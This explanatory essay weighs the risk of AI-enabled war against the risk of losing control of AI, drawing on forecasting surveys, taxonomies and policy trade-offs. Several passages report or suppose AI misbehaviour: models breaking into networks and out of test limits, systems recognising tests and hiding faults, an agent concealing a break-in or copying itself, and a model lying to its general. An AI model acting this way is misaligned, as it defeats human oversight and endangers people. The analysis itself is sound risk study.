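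A company can profit from talking about a real danger, so its motives don't show whether the danger is real. Doubts about AI's intelligence are more useful here because they affect the two risks differently. An unintelligent AI can't take over the world, but it can still make mistakes such as misreading a cargo list. Someone who thinks AI is overrated should therefore worry less about loss of control, and perhaps more about officers who believe companies' claims about it. They should also expect that no AI will bring decisive military power, but a government that expected a rival's AI to do so might still start a preventive war.

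This doubt has become harder to maintain. During testing in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks. The models could clearly do more than produce plausible text, though this doesn't show that they could take over anything.

### Asking the same forecasters about both

Surveys that ask the same people about both dangers avoid comparing an optimist's view of one with a pessimist's view of the other. The first large survey of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters and published its results in 2023. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert forecast for 2100 was a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 6 per cent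 chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The table shows the median forecasts for nuclear weapons and AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

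Different specialists forecast the nuclear and AI risks, so only the superforecasters' column compares the two risks using the same group's forecasts. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they expected about one in five AI catastrophes to kill everyone, compared with one in 50 nuclear catastrophes. They also expected the nuclear danger to come sooner, giving a 0.5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe.

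Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. A comment under the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* says the tournament's estimates for extinction by AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent, leaving out the most extreme answers at each end. How organisers recruited people may explain part of the gap between the groups. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

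*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI examined each other's arguments. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, and neither group's estimate changed much during the project.

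By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance to the progress that AI made on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is not a strong reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of the danger, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the checked questions, and people's accuracy had almost no connection with how much long-run risk they saw.

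The newest forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about a catastrophe of the same size (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
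| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

The 67 per cent in the last column probably includes some risk from war as well as from loss of control, though how much is unknown. If a false AI report set off a nuclear war, some forecasters might count it as an AI catastrophe and others as a nuclear one. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

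*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey on both subjects, of 111 national security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. In the same survey, 54 per cent believed that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

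The 33 per cent is a probability and the 54 per cent is a share of respondents, so comparing them doesn't show which danger the respondents considered greater. AI outside human control also isn't necessarily a catastrophe, and only one respondent in four gave a chance of 10 per cent or more to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

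In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of harm from AI and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The estimates for weapons and cyberattacks, and for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, stayed above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died, so we can infer little from these answers about the risk of hundreds of millions of deaths. A reader of the summary *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* asked whether AI had increased the risks at all, or had merely become associated with everything that could go wrong.

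### Expected deaths and future generations

People who agree on the odds can still disagree about priorities. In an invented example, war has a 10 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and an uncontrolled AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases (10 per cent of 800 million, and 1 per cent of eight billion).

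Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If 80 billion people would otherwise live in the future, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an average loss of 800 million of those lives, in addition to the 80 million deaths. The war would prevent none of those future lives if the survivors rebuild. Someone who counts future generations will therefore give priority to the risk of losing control of AI, though the two risks may seem equally bad if only people alive today count.

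The war could still be as bad. Suppose it has a probability *r* of causing a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The expected loss of future lives is then 10 per cent × *r* × 80 billion, which equals the 800 million expected from losing control of AI when *r* is 10 per cent. This break-even point is the same however many future people there are. The philosophical argument therefore depends on how often survivors of such a war would fail to rebuild, a practical question that nobody can answer well.

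The superforecasters' real estimates are close to those in the example. If a nuclear catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, their 4 per cent chance implies an expected loss of 0.4 per cent of humanity, about the same as from extinction by AI. But that figure covers every nuclear war. If AI helped to cause only a quarter of them, the expected loss from those wars would be 0.1 per cent.

### Degrees of loss of control

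Losing control of AI would not necessarily cause extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, classify cases by severity (how many people they harm and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to stop). They placed 12 scenarios from other researchers on these two scales and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but it is fairly easy to contain and does too little damage to count as a national-level event in the US government's risk assessments. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at enormous cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

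A fair comparison should match each degree of loss of control with a war of similar size. An AI that disabled hospitals and power stations for a month before engineers removed it would be a bounded loss of control, and a large nuclear war would be far worse. The argument that loss of control is the greater danger depends mainly on the strict cases. Stix and colleagues leave out the possibility that people survive but no longer govern themselves, because its nature is too uncertain. That outcome might kill fewer people than a nuclear war but be harder to reverse.

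### Which would come first, and who would notice?

A catastrophic war could happen this year, but strict loss of control would probably need more capable AI than exists now. How long that takes to arrive depends on the pace of progress. Of the practitioners that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed, 63 per cent expected systems resembling AGI by 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 for a demanding milestone, AI that beats the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the practitioners are right, there is little time between the two risks, and a government that planned to deal with war first might run out of time to prepare for loss of control.

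War usually comes with some warning, as troops move and diplomats leave. A surprise attack may come with only minutes of warning, but the crisis before it tends to be visible. There were also warnings about AI in 2026, when several models broke out of the limits their testers had set, and developers can learn from such failures. But a more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it ended, so a year without such failures could mean either that the problem was solved or that the systems had become better at hiding it. In their foreword to the survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that specialists can't agree on whether loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

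People also might not be able to stop an AI that had escaped their control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had gone beyond its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. 48 per cent of respondents said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, and another 26 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible.

This comparison depends on how much AI adds to the risk of war, and the evidence on that is limited to war games, small experiments and a few incidents. There are also two centuries of data on the frequency and size of wars, and decades of records of false alarms, but these mostly tell us about wars without AI. The evidence on loss of control is similarly limited, with laboratory tests and break-ins but no disaster. The path to catastrophe is better understood for war, because we know what happens after a government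 orders a launch, while the last steps from a disobedient system to the end of humanity remain conjecture.

### How each makes the other more likely

Armed forces in a hurry may accept AI that they can't fully control. In its January 2026 strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI act as its developers or users intend. The Pentagon's judgement might be sensible for software that sorts photographs, but it is much riskier for agents that can send orders.

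In their August 2026 study, Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways in which smaller wars could make losing control of AI more likely. First, an army that is losing is under pressure to deploy AI, and may skip safety work that takes time or reduces performance. Second, war gives AI more to do. A country that has lost many of its officials might let AI coordinate supplies, read secret messages and issue instructions, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. Third, war makes failures harder to find and fix. Outsiders may not see what is happening in a combat zone or be able to tell whether an AI caused it, and there may be no authority able to reach the computers and shut them down.

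Kempkey and colleagues give objections to each of these links. Armies in danger may prefer weapons they can predict, because unreliable ones could kill their own soldiers. AI could strengthen a weak administration by keeping better records, and satellite images may make war zones easier to watch. Commercial competition might create just as much haste without a war. All three links require smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous. They call this the most speculative part of their study and decline to put numbers on it.

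Even if war makes losing control of AI much more likely, it might add only modestly to the overall risk. Suppose the chance of war is 10 per cent, and the chance of losing control is 2 per cent in peace and 6 per cent in war. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 per cent. War triples the risk in this example, but preventing every war would lower the overall risk by only a sixth, to 2 per cent. Racing to develop AI could add more risk than fighting, because it shortens testing in peacetime too.

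A war might delay the danger of losing control of AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043 at 10 per cent, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI beyond that year at 70 per cent, which gives a 7 per cent chance of delay. The forecast in the essay's title looks much less plausible after three years of rapid progress, but its point that ruined factories can't make advanced chips still holds. This is no reason to want a war, and the survivors might rebuild AI with even less caution.

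Losing control of AI could also lead to war, because people may mistake a runaway system for an enemy. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* reports that Hugging Face noticed the break-in but didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed it. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit EleutherAI, said that people would have treated it as an act of cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. Nonzero also describes a hypothetical case in which someone uses an AI agent to black out part of the American power grid. If Washington blamed Beijing before it found the culprit, it might retaliate against a government that had done nothing.

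A government could also attack because it correctly believed that a rival was losing control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list this as one reason to sabotage a project to build superintelligence. But the rival would also want to stop a runaway system, though it would not want to stop a weapon that obeyed it. The two sides might therefore shut the system down together if the rival believed a warning about it, but they might go to war if the rival thought the warning was a trick to make it give up its lead.

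### Borderline cases

Deception is one sign of loss of control, but the rules of Payne's tournament allowed bluffing, and the models had no human superiors to deceive. A model that bluffs the enemy for its government is doing what human generals have long done. But if it lies to its own general about the enemy's forces to get permission to attack, the general has begun to lose control, even if the attack succeeds.

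The three all-out nuclear wars in that tournament show that it can be hard to infer a model's intentions from the outcome. Gemini chose one, and random accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into the other two. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to reading these results as evidence of a willingness that Claude lacked, because Claude may just have been luckier. After a real war like these, investigators would have to separate what the model chose from what the equipment did, probably with much of the evidence destroyed.

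An AI could also exceed its orders without turning against anyone. For example, a government might tell an agent to map a rival's computer networks, and the agent might break into the rival's missile-warning system to make the map more complete. The rival may then conclude that a first strike is coming. If the operators can see what the agent did and stop it, the break-in is the kind of mistake that could start a human-made war. If the agent hides the break-in from them or copies itself elsewhere to keep working, they have lost control of it.

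An incident somewhere between deliberate war and loss of control may already have happened. On the second day of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). No politician had decided to attack an ally. Biddle compares such incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, while others see the first signs of machines with bad intentions. A break-in looks the same in either case, so telling them apart requires knowing what instructions the model received and what it did when people tried to stop it.

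A flash war could count as both a war fought with AI and a loss of control. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that if machines fight faster than people can follow, people no longer control the violence, and nobody has a good answer for how to end such a war. This could happen even if every weapon worked as its designers intended. Stix and colleagues count malfunctions as a possible cause of loss of control even when no system is misaligned, so they could include a flash war that a malfunction set off. The narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would exclude it, so two forecasters who expect the same event could classify it differently.

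### Would aligned AI keep the peace?

An AI that perfectly obeys its user can still serve an aggressor. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that obeys a dictator or a military commander. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI and preventive war as separate risks. They argue that the three rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

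Solving alignment could even make a preventive war more tempting. A government may hope that a rival with powerful but unreliable AI will hesitate to use it, but it would lose that hope if the rival learned to make the AI completely obedient. In the worked example of preventive war, the declining state attacks when it thinks the rival's AI is likely enough to give the rival decisive power, and alignment makes that more likely.

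Alignment would help more with wars that nobody wants. A system that reliably did what its users meant would flag an ambiguous cargo list to an analyst, and it would acknowledge an accident when its government wanted it to. But an aligned system can still make mistakes. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo had no hostile aim for alignment to remove, and even perfect alignment might not have prevented its error.

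Developers could instead train AI to refuse to take part in aggression, such as planning an unprovoked invasion. This would restrain some leaders, but the AI would also sometimes overrule an elected government, perhaps after misjudging who had started a war. Armed forces would call that a loss of control and buy a more obedient system, and a government planning an invasion would have the most reason to buy one.

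Peace between countries would not solve the problem of losing control of AI. Companies in friendly countries can still race each other for customers and skip safety tests, and engineers would still not know how to guarantee the goals of a system more capable than themselves. Peace would, however, remove one reason to rush AI development and make it easier to agree on limits.

### Remedies that help with both, and remedies that conflict

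Independent testing helps with both dangers, because the same laboratory could check whether a model invents facts, recommends escalation or conceals what it is doing. Shanahan and Reiner say the US government does not have enough independent capacity to do this testing. Limiting what AI can do also helps. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, so one that summarises intelligence should have no way to send orders. That would limit the damage from both a false report and a model that acts against its instructions.

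Some firm limits on military AI already have wide support. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 96 per cent of their respondents wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 per cent supported a ban on autonomous military action. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, call for measures to prevent accidents, cyberattacks and failures of autonomous systems, and suggest that fear of these could build public support for cooperation, as fear of nuclear war once did. Washington and Beijing could use the same channel to warn each other about a runaway model or a stray drone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* favours policies that would be useful however AI develops, so policymakers would not first have to settle which danger is greater.

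Other measures reduce one danger by increasing the other.

| Measure | Effect on the risk of war | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project | Could provoke retaliation | Could stop an unsafe project |
| Spreading data centres out and backing them up | Makes a first strike less attractive | Makes a runaway system harder to shut down |
| Building remote off switches into military AI | An enemy who might find the switch has more reason to strike first | Gives operators a way to stop a disobedient system |
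| Letting AI answer cyberattacks automatically | Leaves people less time to identify the attacker | Could block a runaway system that is breaking in |

Automatic cyber defence may be the hardest of these to avoid. The Progressive reports that OpenAI wants developers to build automated defences fast enough to match AI's growing ability to attack, and objects that this would remove people from defence as well as attack. A defender can reduce the conflict by letting software block intrusions but requiring a person to approve any counterattack, since blocking a runaway system doesn't require striking back at whoever seems to have sent it.

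A country that slows down alone faces a similar trade-off. It gets more time for testing, which makes its AI easier to control, and a rival that feared being overtaken has less reason to attack. But if the rival keeps going, the country that slowed down may come to fear falling behind, and could then consider a preventive war itself.
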